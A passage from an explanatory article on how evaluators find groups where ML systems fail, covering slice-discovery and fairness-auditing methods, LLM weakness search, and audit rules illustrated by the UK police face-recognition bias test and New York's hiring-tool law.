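The skin-cancer group is also less alarming than it sounds. It contained 721 harmless lesions and 17 cancers, so at 5% accuracy the model must have classified nearly all the harmless ones as malignant. The clustering is based partly on the model's predictions, which tends to produce groups with extreme error rates, so this group may mostly be a collection of false alarms. Finding it is still useful, particularly if the lesions share a colour or size that a dermatologist can recognise. In a controlled test, though, where the researchers added a hospital tag to X-rays to mislead the model, the discovered groups recovered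 the true gap.

### When better models do worse

Finding unnamed failing groups can also challenge the idea that a proxy only needs to rank systems correctly. Models that score better on data from one setting usually score better in another. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show that this pattern can reverse for a large part of the new data, so that models with better scores in the first setting do worse there. Many researchers take the usual pattern as a sign that misleading clues rarely do much harm.

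Suppose model X is more accurate than model Y at one hospital, and both then assess 1,000 patients at another:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct among 750 patients | 525 (70%) | 555 (74%) |
| Correct among the other 250 | 240 (96%) | 150 (60%) |
| **Correct overall** | **765 (76.5%)** | **705 (70.5%)** |

Model X is also better overall at the second hospital, but it is worse for three-quarters of the patients there. The overall result hides this because the model's lead on the remaining quarter outweighs those losses.

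The researchers' algorithm, OODSelect, looks for such subsets. They train many models on data from one setting and record which cases each model gets right in another. The algorithm then selects a fixed number of those cases so that, across models, accuracy on them has the lowest possible correlation with accuracy in the first setting. Because the algorithm searches for a reversal, the researchers check the result on models that were not used in the selection.

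The researchers trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays. Across all 71,433 images from a new hospital, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86, but in a subset of 55,000 images it was −0.60. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets. It was near zero for the images that models most often got wrong, so the algorithm hadn't just collected hard images. In photographs from wildlife cameras, the correlation fell from 0.89 overall to −0.77 in a subset of 1,000, which included animals partly hidden from view or photographed in infrared. In a set of drawings, the algorithm found a clear reversal in only about 6% of the cases.

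In Jarvis (2026), *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the best model on average could be the worst for 6–75% of the new data. The published figures don't fully support this claim. Those percentages are the sizes of the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. Better models tended to do somewhat worse on these subsets, but the best model wasn't necessarily the worst.

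The method suits people who build benchmarks better than a hospital with one model to check, because it used up to 4,200 models per dataset. It also gives no reliable description of the cases it selects. For the X-rays, medical records helped show that the subset contained more patients with certain conditions affecting the lining of the lungs, but most datasets have no such records.

### Searching combinations of recorded features

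Sometimes evaluators record the relevant features but don't check the right combination of them. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. A program accepts every Black man and every white woman, and rejects every Black woman and every white man. It accepts half of each race and half of each sex, so a breakdown by race or by sex alone shows nothing wrong.

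Checking four combinations is easy. But with 18 yes-or-no features, there are more than 260,000 ways to choose which features a group's members must have in common, and evaluators may also want groups with more complicated definitions. They can't demand equal results for every conceivable group either, because the people a system gets wrong are themselves a group. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the search to a family of groups with simple definitions and ask whether any of them satisfies

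group's share of cases × |group's rate − overall rate| > tolerance.

The rate can be the acceptance rate or the false alarm rate. For false alarms, the group's share counts only members for whom an alarm would be false. Multiplying by the share keeps the audit from flagging chance differences in tiny groups, but it also lets large failures in small groups pass. For the chatbot's failure rate in language B, the formula gives 0.10 × (0.20 − 0.065), or 0.0135. An audit would catch this problem with a tolerance of 0.01 but not with a tolerance of 0.02.

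Finding the worst group is as hard as a standard problem in machine learning. Suppose a program accepts half of all people, and a group with share α has an acceptance rate that is β above average. Anyone can then predict the program's decisions by guessing "accept" inside the group and "reject" outside it. These guesses are right with probability

1/2 + 2αβ.

For a group with a below-average rate, the guesses are reversed. In the example, Black women have α = 1/4 and β = 1/2, and guessing "reject" for them and "accept" for everyone else is right 75% of the time. Finding a badly treated group therefore amounts to finding a rule that predicts the decisions better than chance.

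Theorists call the search for a rule that beats chance *weak agnostic learning*. Under standard assumptions, no fast method can always solve it, even for groups defined by simple combinations of features. But ordinary learning programs often succeed on real data anyway, so the same equivalence also provides a practical method. An auditor can train such a program to predict the system's decisions from race, sex and age, using only people whose true outcome was negative if the audit is for false alarms. If the program beats chance by enough on fresh data, the auditor has found a group to investigate, though a failing group may still exist if it doesn't.

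### Error bounds for many groups at once

An auditor who searches thousands of groups will find some that look bad by chance. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, calculate bounds that hold for all the groups at once. They bootstrap the test data and, in each new sample, record the largest deviation of any group's result from its original value, after adjusting for group size. The deviation that only 5% of the new samples exceed sets the margin for every group. Because the method uses the largest deviation, the auditor can pick the worst-looking group afterwards and its bound will still be valid, at least with a large sample.

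With these bounds, an auditor can *certify* that a group's performance is adequate or *flag* groups where it isn't. Certification limits the chance of even one false certificate, while flagging has a weaker guarantee that limits the expected share of flags that are false. Cherian and Candès chose the stricter rule for certificates because they consider it worse to declare a failing group safe than to investigate a sound one.

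They tried this on data about 6,781 people scored by COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending that ProPublica investigated. They looked for combinations of race, sex and age with a false alarm rate at least 5 percentage points above average, and allowed about 10% of the flags to be wrong. The audit flagged nearly every group of people under 25. The racial gap that ProPublica had reported was concentrated among younger Black defendants, and other young people also had high false alarm rates.

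Even with the guarantees, the audit can miss most of the groups it should certify when the sample is small. In one of their simulations, it certified about 15% of those groups with 100 cases and 71% with 1,600. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes a test with more statistical power than the usual t-test, especially when the measurements are skewed.

If there are infinitely many groups to check, Cherian and Candès suggest splitting the data, using one part to find a few groups that may be failing and the other to test only those groups. The same split would help with any algorithm that searches for failing groups.

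### Do the tools lead people to the right conclusion?

Somebody has to work out what the images in a cluster have in common before the cluster can help fix anything. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people get this right. They showed 15 computer science students sets of 20 images from a model that detects objects in photographs. Some sets came from Domino, some from another algorithm called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the model's mistakes. For each set, the students described a group on which they thought the model did badly.

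The researchers then collected more images matching each description and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below normal. They found enough images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random mistakes | 35% |

Only the difference between Domino and the random mistakes was statistically significant. Domino may also have had a small advantage, because the researchers used CLIP to find the matching images and Domino uses CLIP to group them.

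A clear theme did not make a description more likely to be right. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted the student's description, 60% of descriptions were correct, about the same as for all sets from the two algorithms (61%). Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the algorithms look for errors. Suppose a model misses 30% of skiers whether or not it is snowing. An algorithm could gather 20 missed skiers in falling snow, and someone who saw only those images might blame the snow. Only a fresh sample of snowy photographs, including ones the model got right, would show that it misses skiers no more often in snow.

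People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each set, and all three named the same group for only 25% of the sets from the algorithms and three different groups for 30%. In one of the easier cases, all three realised that the model did poorly at finding broccoli on pizza.

Groups found automatically can also mislead developers who use them without looking at the images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared models by their average accuracy across groups. On one dataset, this comparison helped pick a good model when it used true group labels, but it was about the same as picking at random when it used groups from an automatic method.

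### Searching for weaknesses in language models

Language models answer such varied questions that a list of categories drawn up in advance is likely to miss something. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to describe the skill each benchmark question requires, then clusters the descriptions into a tree that runs from broad skills to narrow ones. The method works down the tree and reports skills on which the evaluated model scores significantly below a chosen level. On a mathematics benchmark, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions on counting combinations and arrangements, but 49.1% of questions on using trigonometry to analyse shapes.

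The method tests many skills without correcting for their number, so some of the weaknesses it reports may be due to chance. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, study this problem. Their procedure, JANUS, starts with a list of yes-or-no properties of the questions, such as whether a question is long. It compares error rates with and without each property, then shuffles the yes-or-no labels to create decoys that have no real connection with the errors. The estimated share of false findings at a given threshold is

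(share of decoys that pass × number of real properties) / number of real properties that pass.

JANUS keeps the properties that pass a threshold at which this share is at most 10%. It confirms a property only if separate questions show a gap of at least 10 percentage points in the same direction.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find codes in linked tables in a test built to contain a known difficulty. It got 65% of the questions with long chains of lookups wrong, compared with 7.5% of those with short chains, and JANUS confirmed this pattern. JANUS did not confirm any patterns in samples from two public benchmarks.

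The errors on those benchmarks may still have followed a pattern. The samples had 150 and 115 questions, and in simulations JANUS reliably confirmed a single pattern only if the gap was about 36 points in the larger sample and 46 in the smaller. It usually missed a gap of 15 points, which could matter a great deal to users. A standard correction for multiple tests reached the same results and produced fewer false reports in simulations, so the decoys offered no clear advantage.

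Other researchers generate new tests, because searching an existing benchmark can't reveal a weakness that none of its questions test. *FailureAtlas* (2025) does this for text-to-image models, and *ProbeLLM* (2026) for language models. *ProbeLLM* reports that models with higher error rates have more clusters of failures (a correlation of 0.86) and takes this as a sign that they fail in more varied ways. But having more errors may be enough to produce more clusters, even if the errors are no more varied.

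It is also hard to define an error in free text, so *BehaviorBox* (2025) looks for kinds of text on which two language models perform differently. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) has people label a limited number of cases by whether they belong to a failing group, then uses those labels to find the rest of the group.

### Failures that the search can't see

Nearly all of these methods start from a record of which cases the system got wrong. Domino uses true labels, EvalTree uses the score on each question, and JANUS uses a fixed scoring rule. Kearns and colleagues' audit of false alarms and Cherian and Candès's COMPAS audit need true outcomes. If an evaluator supplies proxy scores instead, the methods will look for groups with poor proxy scores.

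Suppose the chatbot's developers didn't think to compare languages and ran a discovery algorithm on the judge's verdicts. The judge flags 6.4% of conversations in each language, so the recorded failures aren't concentrated in B. Kearns and colleagues' formula gives zero for B at any tolerance or sample size. Expert labels, however, would put 200 of the 650 failures, or 31%, in B.

The search could also lead the developers to the wrong group. Of the judge's 640 flags, 195 are false alarms. If those share a topic or writing style, the algorithm may report a failing group whose answers are fine. A toxicity classifier that tends to flag harmless text in a particular dialect would produce such a group.

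The developers can avoid this problem by searching for the judge's errors instead of the chatbot's. Among conversations that both the judge and an expert have assessed, they look for groups where the two often disagree. The judge is wrong on 18.4% of conversations in B but only 2.4% in A. The search still needs many expert labels. A random sample of 200 conversations would typically contain about four disagreements in each language, among 20 conversations in B and 180 in A. A gap that large would arise by chance about 0.4% of the time, which is convincing if the developers are comparing ten groups but not if they are comparing a hundred.

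The developers could also form the groups before anyone labels a conversation. Bissoto and colleagues removed the true labels from Domino's clustering step, so their version can sort new, unlabeled cases, although they still needed labels to measure each group's accuracy. If the developers sorted the conversations into 15 clusters by content alone and sent 50 random ones from each to experts, they would need 750 labels. The 50 from a cluster of language B conversations would include about ten failures, compared with two or three from a typical language A cluster. This would work only if the embedding model separated the two languages, which is likely, but it might not separate two dialects or two groups of patients whose scans look alike.

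## Audits and legal requirements

The chatbot's developers can check for failures in a particular language at any time, because they hold the conversations and can pay experts to read them. An outsider who suspects such a failure has to get access to the conversations first.

### What an auditor needs

To show that a system fails in a subgroup, an auditor needs the system's outputs, the true outcomes, the group each case belongs to, and the right to choose which cases to examine. An auditor who lacked any of the last three could miss the chatbot's failure in language B. Without the true outcomes, the auditor would have only the judge's flags, which show no gap between the languages. If nobody recorded the language of each conversation, the auditor couldn't compare expert labels by language. If the auditor could examine only flagged conversations, B would look slightly better than A.

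What auditors can get depends largely on whom they work for:

| | Internal team | Contracted auditor | Independent auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | All of them | Those the client supplies | Those anyone can get by using the product |
| True outcomes | If the organisation records them | If the client records them or pays for labels | Only by collecting them or finding a partner who has them |
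| Group membership | Often unrecorded | Often unrecorded | From volunteers, or inferred |
| Choice of sample | Free | By agreement with the client | Free for test cases, but no access to real ones |

Internal teams have the best access and sometimes act on what they find. Essex Police paused its live face recognition after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. But an organisation can also keep its results private.

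Contracted auditors depend on their clients. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites interviews in which auditors working under New York City's hiring law described trouble getting the data they needed. Independent auditors can publish what they like but have to find their own evidence. Buolamwini and Gebru could test gender classifiers from outside because anyone could submit a photograph and they knew who was in the ones they used. Nobody could have tested the health-care algorithm that way because the evidence was in patients' records.

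### The test of police face recognition

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, had unusually good access when it tested the face-recognition software in the Police National Database. Police use the software to identify someone from a CCTV frame or phone picture. It compares the face with about 19 million custody photographs and returns the closest matches, which a trained operator and then an investigating officer should check. Forces run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

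NPL was a contracted auditor, commissioned by the Home Office, which provides the system. But it used photographs of 401 volunteers, taken for an earlier test of another algorithm. The volunteers, who included 98 Asian, 111 Black and 168 White people, had stated their own ethnicity and gender, and NPL knew who was in each photograph. It mixed these photographs with about 180,000 custody images, split equally between men and women of the three ethnic groups.

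The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the test database, which measure sensitivity (the share that find the right person). Another 3,914 searches, for volunteers who weren't in the database, measure the false alarm rate (the share that return a stranger).

With no minimum score for a match, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. That is nearly perfect for every group, but software without a minimum always returns somebody, even if the person isn't in the database. Police can set a threshold, a similarity score below which the software returns nothing:

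| Threshold | Sensitivity, all | False alarms, all | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 8.4% | 14.9% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

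The last four columns give each group's false alarm rate. At 0.80, the rate was 5.5% for Black people as a whole, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for White people. A breakdown by ethnicity alone would not have shown how heavily the false alarms among Black people were concentrated in women.

Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false alarms but opened a gap in sensitivity, which was 98% for Asian, 91% for White and 87% for Black volunteers. The two gaps affect different people. Police may fail to identify the person in the picture when the software misses a match, whereas a false alarm can bring a stranger into an investigation.

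Many news reports said that the software wrongly matched Black women almost 100 times as often as White women. That ratio compares 9.9% with 0.1%, but the standard error of the 0.1% figure is also 0.1%, so the true ratio could be far from 100. For White people overall, the estimate and its standard error are both 0.04%, as expected if every false match came from a single volunteer's photographs. The difference between the groups is still far too large to be chance, since the rate for Black women is 5% or more even after allowing for its margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

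NPL also estimated who would appear in false matches if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of the top-ranked wrong matches, although they account for 1% of the arrests NPL used. White men would make up 29%, compared with 69% of arrests.

The test used mostly sharp, well-posed photographs and a database about a hundredth of the size of the real one. The real database gives many more chances of a false match. NPL didn't examine whether officers catch the software's mistakes, so the test can't show how many innocent people police investigated. It also covers only one version of one product. Police were using version 5.5 when 5.9 was current, and Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports the manufacturer's claim that its upgrades had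 greatly reduced bias.

### Who knew, and what they did

Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false matches for women than for men and uneven performance across racial groups, as Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) shared its first findings with the Home Office in March 2024. Ministers learned of them in October 2024, and NPL delivered a final report in April 2025, according to *Police*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026). The public saw the results on 4 December 2025, 21 months after the Home Office did. The data protection regulator, the ICO, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had heard only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office.

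Police chiefs had learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. They reversed the order the following month because forces complained about getting fewer leads. Documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained show that the share of searches returning a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. In a statement quoted by DESIblitz, the police lead for the database defended the reversal as the best way to protect the public from people who could cause harm.

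The number of leads is a poor proxy for the software's usefulness, because a search that returns the wrong person also counts as a lead. On NPL's photographs, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 reduced sensitivity by only 8 points. So either most of the lost leads were false matches, or real police images are so poor that true matches often score below the higher threshold. Tracing a sample of the lost leads could have settled this, but no such check appears in the published accounts.

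The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. The Home Office's own summary puts sensitivity at over 99% at the setting police use. In NPL's results, sensitivity is that high only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, which suggests that police use a threshold in that range, where the gaps in false alarms are large. The summary nevertheless describes the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

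Officials relied on the human checks and reissued training on them. In November 2026, police inspectors reported that some investigators didn't know a match was only intelligence and needed further enquiries, and that officers had relied too heavily on matches in a small number of cases. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the Guardian's coverage of these findings. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but a letter from a UK Parliament committee later cited alleged cases, one of them after NPL's results came out.

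Police forces can start using a replacement algorithm in 2027. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) calls it "without bias". The department's earlier summary said only that police could use it at settings with no significant demographic variation. But the old software also had no significant variation in false alarms at a setting of 0.85, so the variation depends on the setting police choose.

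### What the rules ask for

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent *bias audit* every year and publish a summary. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates the share selected in each sex and racial group, and in each combination of the two. For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor uses the share scoring above the median. Dividing a group's share by the highest group's share gives the *impact ratio*. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the law sets no minimum.

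These requirements don't include evidence of which applicants could do the job. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group would do the job well. A tool selects 40 men and 40 women, so the impact ratio is 1. But 36 of the selected men would do well, compared with 24 of the selected women. The tool has passed over 14 capable men and 26 capable women, and the audit doesn't detect the difference. One reason for the omission is that employers never see how rejected applicants would have performed. Unequal selection rates are still worth knowing about in their own right.

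The audits have trouble measuring even selection rates. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 of them and found that missing demographic data could often hide a ratio below 0.8 between two groups' selection rates. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.84. If it also selects 10 of 50 applicants whose sex wasn't recorded, and all 50 are women, the ratio would be 0.69.

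Compliance is hard to judge. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, although nearly all of those companies use applicant-tracking software. But employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools, so a missing audit doesn't prove a breach. *Null Compliance* (2024) is named after this problem. The city also keeps no public register, and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

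In December 2025 the state comptroller, New York's public auditor, called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff found 17 possible breaches among 32 companies, while the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

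The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, separately for each official language of the member states. That would help reveal a classifier that fails in Maltese, but not one that fails in Arabic or in a dialect of English. The Act also doesn't specify how platforms should determine whether a decision was right. A platform that counted only decisions reversed on appeal as errors would miss harmful posts that the classifier allowed, as well as wrongly removed posts whose authors never appealed.

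The EU AI Act goes further for *high-risk* systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and medicine. Providers must examine their data for possible biases and declare how accurate the system is. They must also describe how it performs for specific groups, but only "when appropriate". Accuracy is measured against some record of the truth, but the Act leaves much of the choice of record to providers and technical standards, so a provider could still pick a faulty record, such as health spending.

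These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act, and they will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027. They will apply to systems built into products from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

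The same amendment makes it easier to find out who belongs to which group, because a new Article 4a lets providers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the conditions: the processing must be strictly necessary, other data must be insufficient, and the provider must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. Deletion protects privacy, but a provider may have to collect the data again to check the next version.

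In January 2025, the US FDA issued draft guidance that recommends testing an AI device against a reference standard, such as expert diagnoses, and reporting the results by sex, age, race and other characteristics. These recommendations come closest to what an auditor would want, but FDA guidance doesn't bind manufacturers.

| Rule | Ground truth | Breakdown by group |
|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Not required | Required, by sex, race and their combinations |
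| EU Digital Services Act, largest platforms | Implied by "accuracy", with no set method | Required, by official language |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Implied by "accuracy", with much left to providers and standards | Required "when appropriate" |
| FDA draft guidance, 2025 | Recommended | Recommended |

### Should group-level validation be compulsory?

The British case is the best evidence for a legal duty to publish test results. The Home Office had the results of a sound test it had commissioned, but without such a duty it left the public and the data protection regulator uninformed for well over a year. Recommendations alone have limited effect. Even after the FDA issued its recommendations in 2021, fewer than one in five device summaries gave subgroup results.

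Opponents of mandatory audits can point to the cost. New York's law led some employers to stop using automated hiring tools even though the city wasn't enforcing it, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Whether this hurt applicants depends on how those employers chose people instead, and human recruiters discriminate too. Audits cost less when several tests share the same material. NPL, for example, tested the police software on photographs the Metropolitan Police had already paid for.

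Privacy is a more serious objection. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities want sensitive data to be used for bias checks only when strictly necessary and within close limits. NPL avoided most of this difficulty by testing volunteers who had agreed to further use of their images. That works for faces and voices, but a hospital checking for errors on a rare disease needs data from people who already have it.

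Small samples would remain a problem under any law. At a threshold of 0.85, NPL's 3,914 searches produced only about eight false alarms. The rate was 1.2% for Black women and 0.2% overall, but there were too few false alarms to establish a difference between groups. To measure the rate for Black women at 0.80 to within 2 points instead of 5, NPL would have needed about 390 Black women, nearly as many people as took part in the whole test. A law that required a verdict for every group would therefore produce many unreliable verdicts and tempt companies to merge small groups. It would be better to require reporting of the number of cases and the margin of error, and to allow "too few to tell" as an answer.

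The strongest objection to audit mandates is that companies will do the paperwork and change nothing. In the 13 audit reports behind *Null Compliance*, 96% of impact ratios were above 0.8, and a fifth of the ratios had missing information, mostly for Indigenous groups. An employer can publish such an audit as evidence of fairness even if no one has checked whether the tool picks capable people. But this objection applies more to New York's law than to mandates in general, because that law doesn't require data on true outcomes, lets employers choose much of the data, and relied for two years on a city agency that missed most of the problems.

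The UK plans to require independent bias testing of any technology the police use, with a watchdog that could seek a court order to stop a force from using it. The government still has to write the detailed code. If the code lets a force test software at a threshold of 0.90 but search at 0.70, software that wrongly matches seven in ten Black women at 0.70 could pass the test with no false alarms.
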